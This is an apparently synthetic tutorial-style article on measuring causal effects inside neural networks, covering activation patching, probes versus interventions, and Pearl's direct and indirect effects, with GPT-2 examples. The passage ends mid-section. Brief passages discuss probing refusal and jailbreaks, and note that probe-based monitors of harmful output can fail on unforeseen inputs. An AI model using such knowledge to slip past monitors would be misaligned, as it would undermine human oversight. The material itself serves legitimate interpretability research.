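# Measuring causal effects inside neural networks: indirect effects, baselines, and the difference between correlation, localisation and causal necessity

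## Neural networks as systems one can intervene on

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a piece of text, and computes a long series of intermediate numbers and then an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Mechanistic interpretability studies what those numbers do. In one standard experiment, researchers overwrite some of them while the network runs and record how the output changes. The size of the change is usually what statisticians call an indirect effect, the part of a cause's influence that travels through one intermediate step. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods first developed for questions such as how a drug produces its results.

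Researchers may conclude from these measurements that a component of the network carries certain information, that a behaviour happens there, that the behaviour could not occur without it, or that they understand the mechanism. Each claim needs its own evidence, but it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

### The transformer as a causal graph

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The model uses the resulting vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

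Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives a weight to every token so far, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result at that position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP layer is a small network of artificial neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. Papers name a head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

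Heads and MLP layers do not hand their results along a chain. They add them to a running sum that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If x is the stream when it enters a layer of GPT-2 small, and h₁ to h₁₂ are the heads, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer computes

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

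and passes x″ to the next layer. The old x is still there inside x″. Information can therefore pass around any single component, and one path runs from the token vectors to the output without going through any layer at all. Whatever a component adds also stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, which some heads and neurons seem to do. Almost every difficulty in later sections goes back to this design, because an experimenter who changes one head leaves a great deal of related information flowing past it.

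A network's computation can be drawn as a directed graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that the network computes from it. The graph has no loops, since within one run a later layer never feeds an earlier one. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this view to language models, with the input as an ancestor of every node and the output as a descendant of every node. Each node's value is a deterministic function of its parents' values, so the input determines every value in the graph. Philosophers and statisticians call this a deterministic structural equation model. In medicine or economics, investigators have to guess the graph and estimate the equations, but for a neural network both are already known. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore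 treats the computation graph as the full causal graph by definition.

### Seeing and setting

A falling barometer reading is a sign that a storm is likely, but squeezing the barometer until it shows the same low reading does not change the weather. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first presented in 1994, uses this example to show that ordinary probability cannot distinguish observing a reading from forcing it, because it represents both as "the reading is x". He therefore writes P(y | X = x) for the probability of y after seeing that X is x, and P(y | do(X = x)) for the probability of y after someone has set X to x from outside.

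The do-operator, written do(X = x), replaces the equation that computes X from its causes with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so the change can affect only what lies downstream of X. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) examines how exactly the change of equation and the deletion of arrows correspond, including for graphs with arrows that the equations never use. This case matters for transformers because every component takes its input from the whole residual stream. The wiring diagram therefore has an arrow from each component to everything in later layers, and it doesn't show which arrows carry anything important.

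Suppose an attention head's output, M, is high when a name occurs twice in the text. A researcher collects thousands of prompts and finds that when M is high, the model tends to predict the name that occurs only once. So far the researcher has only observed M. Other heads also respond to the repeated name in these prompts, and any of them could be responsible for the prediction. To set M instead, the researcher takes a prompt in which no name repeats, runs the network as far as that head, overwrites its output with the high value and lets everything downstream recompute. Neither the text nor the rest of the computation up to that point has changed, so any change in the prediction is caused by the overwritten value.

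Pearl also notes that observing X and setting X to the same value must lead to the same prediction about the outcome if whatever determines X is connected to the outcome only through X. A component in a transformer will rarely meet this condition, because the residual stream that feeds an attention head also reaches the output without passing through that head.

### The running example: who gets the drink?

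The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called the task of predicting this word indirect object identification and used it to study GPT-2 small. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. They chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names in the sentence, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

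To score the model they used the logit difference,

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John"),

or in general the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

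The logit difference ignores every word in the vocabulary except the two names. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to other continuations. This is probably also why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, gives an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, since "Mary" can have a higher logit than "John" but a lower one than some third word. The narrowness is mostly an advantage for studying components, because a component that only makes names in general more likely raises both logits and cancels out of the difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the measure because it can detect components that push against the right answer, which measuring probability can miss.

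Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the output and proposed a circuit, a set of components that carries it out. The circuit contains 26 heads.

| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Heads that detect the repeated name (Duplicate Token Heads, and Induction Heads that rely on Previous Token Heads) | Signal, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before and where |
| S-Inhibition Heads (four) | Bring that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for the subject) |
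| Name Movers (three) | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Backup Name Movers (eight) | Do little of the copying normally, but take on the role when an experimenter disables the Name Movers |
| Negative Name Movers (two) | Lower the score of the name they attend to, and so work against "Mary" |

The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not trace what the MLP layers contribute, although they found that the model fails at the task when they disable all the MLP layers after the first.

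### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

To set a component's activation (the value or vector it produces on a given input), an experimenter needs a replacement value, which usually comes from running the network on a second prompt. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, here "…John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt is an altered version, such as "…Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". These two prompts match token for token except in one place, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. The choice of corrupted prompt affects the result, as the section on baselines explains.

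Zhang and Nanda describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations of the components of interest.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored clean one, and let everything downstream recompute.

The third run is an instance of do(M = m), where m is the value M had in the clean run. Researchers call this replacement "patching" or "activation patching", and some papers call it "causal tracing" or "interchange intervention". If the patched run brings the logit difference back towards its clean value, this component's output affects the choice between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda rescale the result so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery. The experimenter repeats the third run for each component, which takes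 144 runs to cover every head in GPT-2 small.

The experiment also works in the other direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising (restoring), which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, from noising (corrupting), which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. The paper warns that a component can show a large effect in one direction and none in the other. Ablation is similar to corrupting, but it overwrites the activation with zero or with an average over many prompts, to remove the information without supplying the activation from any particular second prompt.

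An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a patch can change a model's output. They ran the model on ordinary prompts like "John gave a drink to" and replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs from prompts in which the two people had swapped roles. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", even though John was still giving the drink in the input text. By patching in activations from other altered prompts, they separated two signals in these heads' output, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The position signal had the larger effect.

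### Why networks make good subjects

In most sciences an experiment of this kind is impossible because of what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Let Y_t(u) be the outcome for a unit u, say a patient, under treatment t, and Y_c(u) the outcome for the same patient under the alternative c. The causal effect on that patient is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). A patient cannot receive both t and c on the same occasion, so nobody can observe both outcomes.

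Holland describes two ways to handle this problem. The statistical one is to estimate an average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual, as a randomised trial does, though the average may not describe any particular patient well. The other is to assume that some things stay constant. People believe they know what a light switch does because they assume that the lamp responds the same way today as it did yesterday, and that flicking the switch once doesn't affect the next try. Holland calls these assumptions temporal stability and causal transience. For most objects, even careful laboratory work can't remove the need to assume them.

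Vig and colleagues point out that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise for a neural network, because a researcher can produce the model's output for the same input under any intervention. This is possible because the network meets Holland's conditions. The weights stay fixed between runs, and a run does not alter them. The same input also gives the same result, as long as the researcher compares logits, which are computed before any word is randomly chosen. A researcher can therefore compute the causal effect on a single prompt without randomisation or a control group. Papers still report averages over hundreds of prompts as a summary, but a researcher who suspects that the average hides variation can check the prompts one by one.

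### What perfect access leaves open

The experimenter must still choose which variables to intervene on. A node in the causal graph can be a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a direction that cuts across many neurons, and Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around how this choice affects the findings. Whether a cause counts as direct also depends on the choice of variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that a direct cause may become an indirect one when the model includes a variable between it and its effect.

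Access to a network also doesn't determine which comparison to make. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and he faults Hume's analysis of causation for missing this. The phrase "the effect of this head" is incomplete without a comparison, just as "the effect of this drug" is incomplete until someone adds "compared with a placebo" or "compared with the older drug". Researchers can compute an effect for any comparison, including comparisons with states that the network would never enter by itself, and Mueller and colleagues note that the choice significantly affects which components appear influential.

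The third gap is that a causal account of a model's answer may not explain it. A full listing of GPT-2 small's arithmetic on the prompt about Mary and John would be a true and complete causal account of its answer, but reading it would help hardly anyone understand that answer. A list of influential components is shorter, but Mueller and colleagues hold that finding them is not enough for mechanistic understanding either. For example, Wang and colleagues could reverse the model's answer by patching four S-Inhibition Heads, but they still listed those heads' attention patterns among the things they did not understand.

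## Correlation: information that can be read but may not be used

The least intrusive way to study activations is to record them without changing them. To find out whether a layer carries information about parts of speech, a researcher runs the network on thousands of words with known labels, stores the activation for each word, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation alone. The network's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h plus a constant, w·h + b. The weights w define a direction in activation space that researchers can intervene on.

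Let Z be the concept and H the activation. If a probe, on examples outside its training data, beats the score it would get by always guessing the commonest label, this is evidence that

p(Z | H) ≠ p(Z),

or in words, that knowing the activation changes the probabilities of the labels. The comparison with guessing matters: if 86% of the words have the same label, a probe with 86% accuracy has learned nothing. Failure proves less than success, since a different kind of probe might have done better.

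### Two neurons that a probe cannot tell apart

Suppose a toy network does the task with Mary and John. Half of its prompts repeat "John", so the right answer is "Mary", and the other half repeat "Mary", so the right answer is "John". Let X be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Two neurons, A and B, both copy X. The output Y is 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". The network computes Y from B alone, so Y = B, and nothing downstream uses A.

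| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the right answer | 100% | 100% |
| p(Y = 1), given that the neuron is seen at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p(Y = 1), given do(neuron = 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prompts on which flipping the neuron changes the answer | none | all |

X causes A, and it also causes Y through B. A and Y are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other. Statisticians call a common cause like X a confounder. We could not tell whether A or B causes Y by collecting more prompts, because A and B agree on every prompt. We can tell by intervening on A: when we force it to 1, the network still answers "Mary" on only half of the prompts.

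Probe accuracy can even be higher for the wrong neuron. Suppose B copies X incorrectly on one prompt in ten, so the network gives the wrong name on those prompts. A probe for the right answer then scores 90% on B and 100% on A. A researcher who ranks neurons by probe accuracy would put A first, even though it is idle. Common causes like X are everywhere in a transformer because of the shared residual stream.

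### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations h predict refusal y, so that p(y \| h) ≠ p(y)? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
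| Intervention | Does p(y \| do(h := h̃)) differ from the ordinary rate of refusal? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this particular prompt, where a jailbreak worked, which h̃ would have produced a refusal? | On this run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change works on other inputs |

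A probe belongs to the first level no matter how accurate it is. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal, as in the case of neuron A.

They also regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable in practice. A researcher can test a counterfactual about a raw activation by rerunning the jailbroken prompt with any replacement value. A claim about a concept, such as "if the layer had encoded this request as harmful, the model would have refused", is harder to test because the researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to encoding harm.

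### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

If the activations preserve the identity of each word, a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling of words from its training data. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained probes to predict these tags as a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

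They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its 0.1-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first layer.

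*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations do hold information about the random tags, because each tag is determined by word identity, which activations encode. The control assumes that they hold none, so that all the accuracy comes from the probe. By this measure, the paper's own probing method would have been the least selective, with 74.5% accuracy on a control task, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

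Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control.

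### Information the task never needed

A probe can pass every such check and still detect something that the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) constructed such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

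A probe for tense nevertheless scored 82.8% on one of the networks trained this way. A probe on the same architecture, trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, scored 82.9%, and guessing would score 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers used random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly equal and above guessing.

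In a synthetic version, the networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half the strings at random, and probes could predict whether a string contained c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden vectors kept less of this useless information. These were not transformers, but a transformer's residual stream should preserve unused information even more easily.

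### Removing the information and watching the behaviour

If a model uses a property, removing it should hurt. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and projected its direction ŵ out of the activation, which for a single direction of length one means

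h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

Then they trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until no probe did better than guessing. They passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Removing any directions can damage the model's predictions, so they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the model the true labels back and retrained the output layer to see whether accuracy recovered.

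| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal. Probes detected the starts of phrases well, yet removing this information did not reduce that accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy and importance had a rank correlation of about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, but the phrase-start result shows that decodable information is not always used.

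The sizes of these effects have held up less well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. For grammatical relations, the procedure had made 779 projections, enough to wipe out BERT's 768-entry vectors. Two gentler methods, which remove roughly one direction per label, passed the random control for all three properties but gave smaller effects. Removing detailed part-of-speech tags left word prediction accuracy at 65% or 71%, compared with 12% in the original study.

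Many studies make the opposite mistake and remove too little, deleting only the one direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of an activation that stores a value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses only the first entry, deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one recovers y perfectly from the second entry. Measuring the model's performance after the deletion therefore shows only whether the model relied on the first copy.

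Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking whether a string holds an odd number of ones. After one direction was deleted, new probes regained their accuracy in nearly every case. On two of the three tasks, single deletions reduced performance by at most 4.9%, whereas deleting directions until probes failed or the budget ran out usually reduced it by 78% to 98%. Deleting random sets of the same size reduced it by under 4%. Performance in these networks depended heavily on the readable information, and the earlier null results came from the method. The same may be true of *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which reports that deleting probe directions in puzzle-solving networks had about the same effect as deleting random ones.

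### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Researchers also test a probe's direction by adding it to the activations and seeing whether the behaviour shifts, which is called steering. The geometry gives reason to expect poor results. Let z be a concept, n an unrelated quantity that varies from prompt to prompt, and h = (z + n, n) the activation. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers z exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But the average activation with the concept differs from the average without it by (1, 0). The probe uses the second entry only to cancel noise, so steering along (1, −1) changes that entry needlessly.

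Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between averages reached 0.60 to 0.89. The order reversed for steering towards truthful answers. When side effects on unrelated text were equal, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between averages. The two steered sentiment about equally well, so the steering gap depends on the concept.

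A direction can also fail because later layers hardly respond to it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured which small changes to the residual stream affect the output in four models. The output was sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, numbering about 1% of the stream's dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Restricting probes to such directions improved steering by 17% to 118% and made detection only 3% worse. Ordinary probes therefore seem to put much of their weight on directions that have little effect on the model's later computation.

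Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used published snapshots to follow six Pythia models through training. Probes for the target variable reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000 in every model. The largest model's own answers separated right from wrong far more slowly, with an AUROC that rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over the whole of training. Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot. Given what Sadeghi and Becker found, this doesn't show that every direction would have failed. But early in training, a probe could read the information when the largest model's answers barely reflected it.

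Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that were on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, while deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features had some effect on the model's answers.

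Probes with higher scores may be more likely to find something the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give up their answers. Deleting directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing in two models, while deleting one with a score of 0.778 in a third reduced the switches by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but even the score of 0.632 was statistically significant, so a significant score is not enough to show that the model uses a direction. When deleting a probe's direction has no effect, a different intervention may still change the behaviour. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppresses the true answer. Deleting the probe's direction restored none of the answers, but deleting the direction of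 the false answer's token restored 11.

### When correlation is enough

Pearl's barometer is useful to a sailor even though it has no influence on the weather. Similarly, a monitor needs only a reliable correlation to warn that a model is about to produce something harmful. Xun makes this argument for probes as early-warning sensors, and neuron A in the toy network would work as one. The risk is that the correlation lasts only as long as the common cause behind it. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes fail when the inputs change, which matters because a monitor is most valuable on inputs its designers did not foresee.

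Probes also take less compute than interventions, as *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes. A researcher can store activations once and train any number of probes on them, whereas every intervention needs a new run of the network. Researchers may therefore be tempted to probe every layer and intervene only where the probes do best.

How well probe results predict the best layers for intervention varies from model to model. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares, layer by layer, how well probes detect a speaker's attributes in speech-recognition models and how much steering there helps. For age in HuBERT, the rank correlation was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent. For sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the best layers were 14 apart. Jiang found a similar mismatch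 in a fine-tuned Pythia model, where the probe performed best at layer 11 but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A probe sweep is a reasonable way to choose which layers to test first, but researchers who test only around its peak may miss the layers where intervention has the most effect.

### Causes that a linear probe misses

A model can be using information even if a probe performs at chance, contrary to what Elazar and colleagues assumed. Suppose neurons C and D are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the output is 1 only when they differ. C alone is uncorrelated with the output, so a probe that predicts the output from C, whether linear or not, gets 50%. Yet flipping C changes the output on every prompt.

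*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in a picture. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly decodable from activations at the objects' positions, yet patching those activations could change the model's prediction. In the last layers, the count was easy to decode from the same positions, but patching them had little effect. The paper's explanation is that attention heads read from these positions in the middle layers but no longer do so in the last layers.

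A component may also store the whole concept in a form that no weighted sum can recover. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that memorise sequences in a nonlinear, onion-like code, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. One of Jiang's small networks may be another example. After 23 directions were deleted, a new linear probe did no better than chance, but the network still solved its task as well as before.

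## The indirect effect: its definition and how it is computed

A patch measures a component's indirect effect, unlike a probe, which only reads the component's activation. Epidemiologists and statisticians defined the indirect effect for medical studies, where it is hard to estimate, but three runs of a neural network are enough to compute it.

### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

Suppose a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself, or it may change how well the drug works. Pearl (2013) uses this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, to separate several questions people might ask about "the effect of the drug".

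Let X be the treatment, with x for the drug and x* for no drug, the reference. Z is the amount of aspirin a patient takes, and Y is the outcome, say 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Z is a mediator because it lies on a path from X to Y. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a given patient would take with the drug, and Z(x*) is the amount without it. Y(x) is the patient's outcome with the drug when we don't control their aspirin dose, while Y(x, z) is the outcome when we set the treatment to x and the dose to z. E[…] is the average over patients.

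The total effect compares the two treatments and lets patients take aspirin as they like:

TE(x, x*) = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)].

An ordinary randomised trial measures it. A health service deciding whether to adopt the drug needs this number because its patients will take aspirin too.

A doctor who wants to know whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect, for which everyone takes the same dose z:

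CDE_z(x, x*) = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)].

There is one such effect for every dose.

The manufacturer may hope to remove the headaches, and may ask whether the drug would still work if it no longer led patients to take extra aspirin. People would go on taking aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts, so no single dose z represents them. The natural direct effect therefore keeps each patient at the dose that he or she would take without the drug:

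NDE(x, x*) = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)].

Pearl describes a patient for whom these effects differ. She takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for her. Her outcomes are then:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Drug | 0 | 1 |

The total effect for this patient is 1, because on the drug she takes aspirin and recovers. The controlled direct effect is 0 without aspirin and 1 with it. The natural direct effect is 0, because she would take no aspirin if she were not on the drug, and the drug has no effect without aspirin.

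### Why holding variables fixed cannot isolate an indirect effect

An experimenter measures a direct effect by holding the aspirin dose fixed, which blocks the path through aspirin. Measuring an indirect effect would require blocking the direct path and letting only the aspirin vary, but the direct path is a single arrow from the drug to the disease, with no variable on it to hold fixed. Holding the drug fixed would stop the aspirin from changing too. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't work either, because the remainder depends on the dose at which the aspirin is held. A year before this paper, Pearl had described the indirect effect as a concept with no operational meaning.

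His solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. The natural indirect effect is the resulting change in the outcome:

NIE(x, x*) = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)].

Nobody takes the drug, so it cannot act directly, but people take as much aspirin as they would have if they had taken the drug. Pearl gives a practical use for the indirect effect. Suppose a law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex, and nothing else in the application reveals it. Any remaining difference between the hiring of men and women must then come through their qualifications. The indirect effect, estimated from data collected before the law, predicts the size of that difference.

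Robins and Greenland defined such effects with counterfactuals in 1992, before Pearl, as Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*. One question they formalised is how much quitting smoking reduces heart attacks other than by changing blood pressure. Their "pure direct effect" compares a person who smokes with the same person after quitting, but with the blood pressure they would have had as a smoker. Pearl adopted this definition and renamed it the "natural" direct effect. He added graphical conditions under which researchers can estimate such effects, and he extended the idea to any chosen set of paths. Robins and Greenland's indirect effect differs from Pearl's, and the difference still causes confusion.

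### When direct and indirect effects add up to the total

The patient who needs both drug and aspirin has a natural indirect effect of 0, because aspirin without the drug doesn't help her. Her direct effect is also 0, even though the drug cures her. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites a similar example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both 0 but the total effect is not.

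Pearl's Theorem 3 gives the relation that always holds:

TE(x, x*) = NDE(x, x*) − NIE(x*, x).

The order of x and x* in the last term matters, because it refers to the reverse change, from drug to no drug. The proof takes one step, which is to subtract and add the same quantity:

TE(x, x*) = {E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x, Z(x*))]} + {E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]}.

The first pair of braces contains the drop in outcome when patients stay on the drug but their aspirin returns to its no-drug level, which is −NIE(x*, x). The second contains the natural direct effect. For the patient in the table, taking away the aspirin while she stays on the drug changes her outcome from 1 to 0, so NIE(x*, x) = −1. Her direct effect is 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

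In a linear system with Z = kX and Y = aX + cZ, changing X from x* to x has a direct effect of a(x − x*) and an indirect effect of ck(x − x*). The reverse change flips both signs, so −NIE(x*, x) equals NIE(x, x*), and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. This is why researchers who worked only with linear models could multiply the coefficients along a path and call the product the indirect effect. A product term such as dXZ in the equation for Y breaks this symmetry, because the aspirin's effect on the outcome then depends on whether the patient is taking the drug.

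The sum works for any linear model, but also for some nonlinear ones. If Y is a function of X plus a function of Z, a given change in Z has the same effect on Y at x as at x*, even if both functions are nonlinear. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, state the condition as no interaction between treatment and mediator on the additive scale.

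### One neuron's part in a biased prediction

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to language models. The input text corresponds to the drug, a neuron or attention head to aspirin, and the model's prediction to recovery. They studied gender bias in several versions of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1.

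Because the ratio varies greatly between sentences, they divided each change by the starting value:

TE = (13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

Changing one word therefore made the ratio nearly 94 times as large. To find out how much of this change passes through a single neuron, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. Run "The nurse said that" and record the ratio, 0.14. This is Y(x*).
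2. Run "The man said that" and store the neuron's activation at the word "man". This is Z(x).
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, overwrite the neuron's activation at the word "nurse" with the stored value, let everything downstream recompute, and record the new ratio. This is Y(x*, Z(x)).

If the third run gave a ratio of 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. In that run, the prompt still contains "nurse", and only this neuron is set to its value for "man". To measure the natural direct effect, the researcher runs "The man said that" with the neuron held at its value for "nurse".

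The indirect effects of single neurons need not add up to the total effect, so they can't be treated as shares of it. In GPT-2 small, averaged over sentences about many professions, the indirect effects of all the single neurons summed to 4.0. Replacing all the neurons at once gave 112.3, which is the entire total effect, because the model then computes as if its input contained "man". Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons amplify one another.

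Part of that gap may come from the scale of measurement. If each of a hundred neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.05 regardless of what the others do, each has an indirect effect of 0.05, and these effects add up to 5. But together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 131, for a joint effect of about 130. On a logarithmic scale, their individual effects would add up exactly to the joint effect.

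Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used such a scale in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, measuring each effect as the logarithm of an odds ratio. They tested whether models recognise that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, whereas "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe something the two did only together. The logit difference from the task with Mary and John is also the logarithm of a ratio. On a logarithmic scale, the nurse sentence goes from about −2.0 to 2.6, a total effect of roughly 4.5 instead of 92.6.

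For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the natural direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, although this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network. They add up when switching a head's value from the one it has on the first text to the one it has on the second changes the output by the same amount, whichever text the rest of the model is given.

### A toy network in which the direction matters

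A network with a single multiplication shows what happens when the two amounts differ. It has a component m and a bypass b, which stands for everything else that carries information from the prompt to the output. The output is

y = m + b + 2mb.

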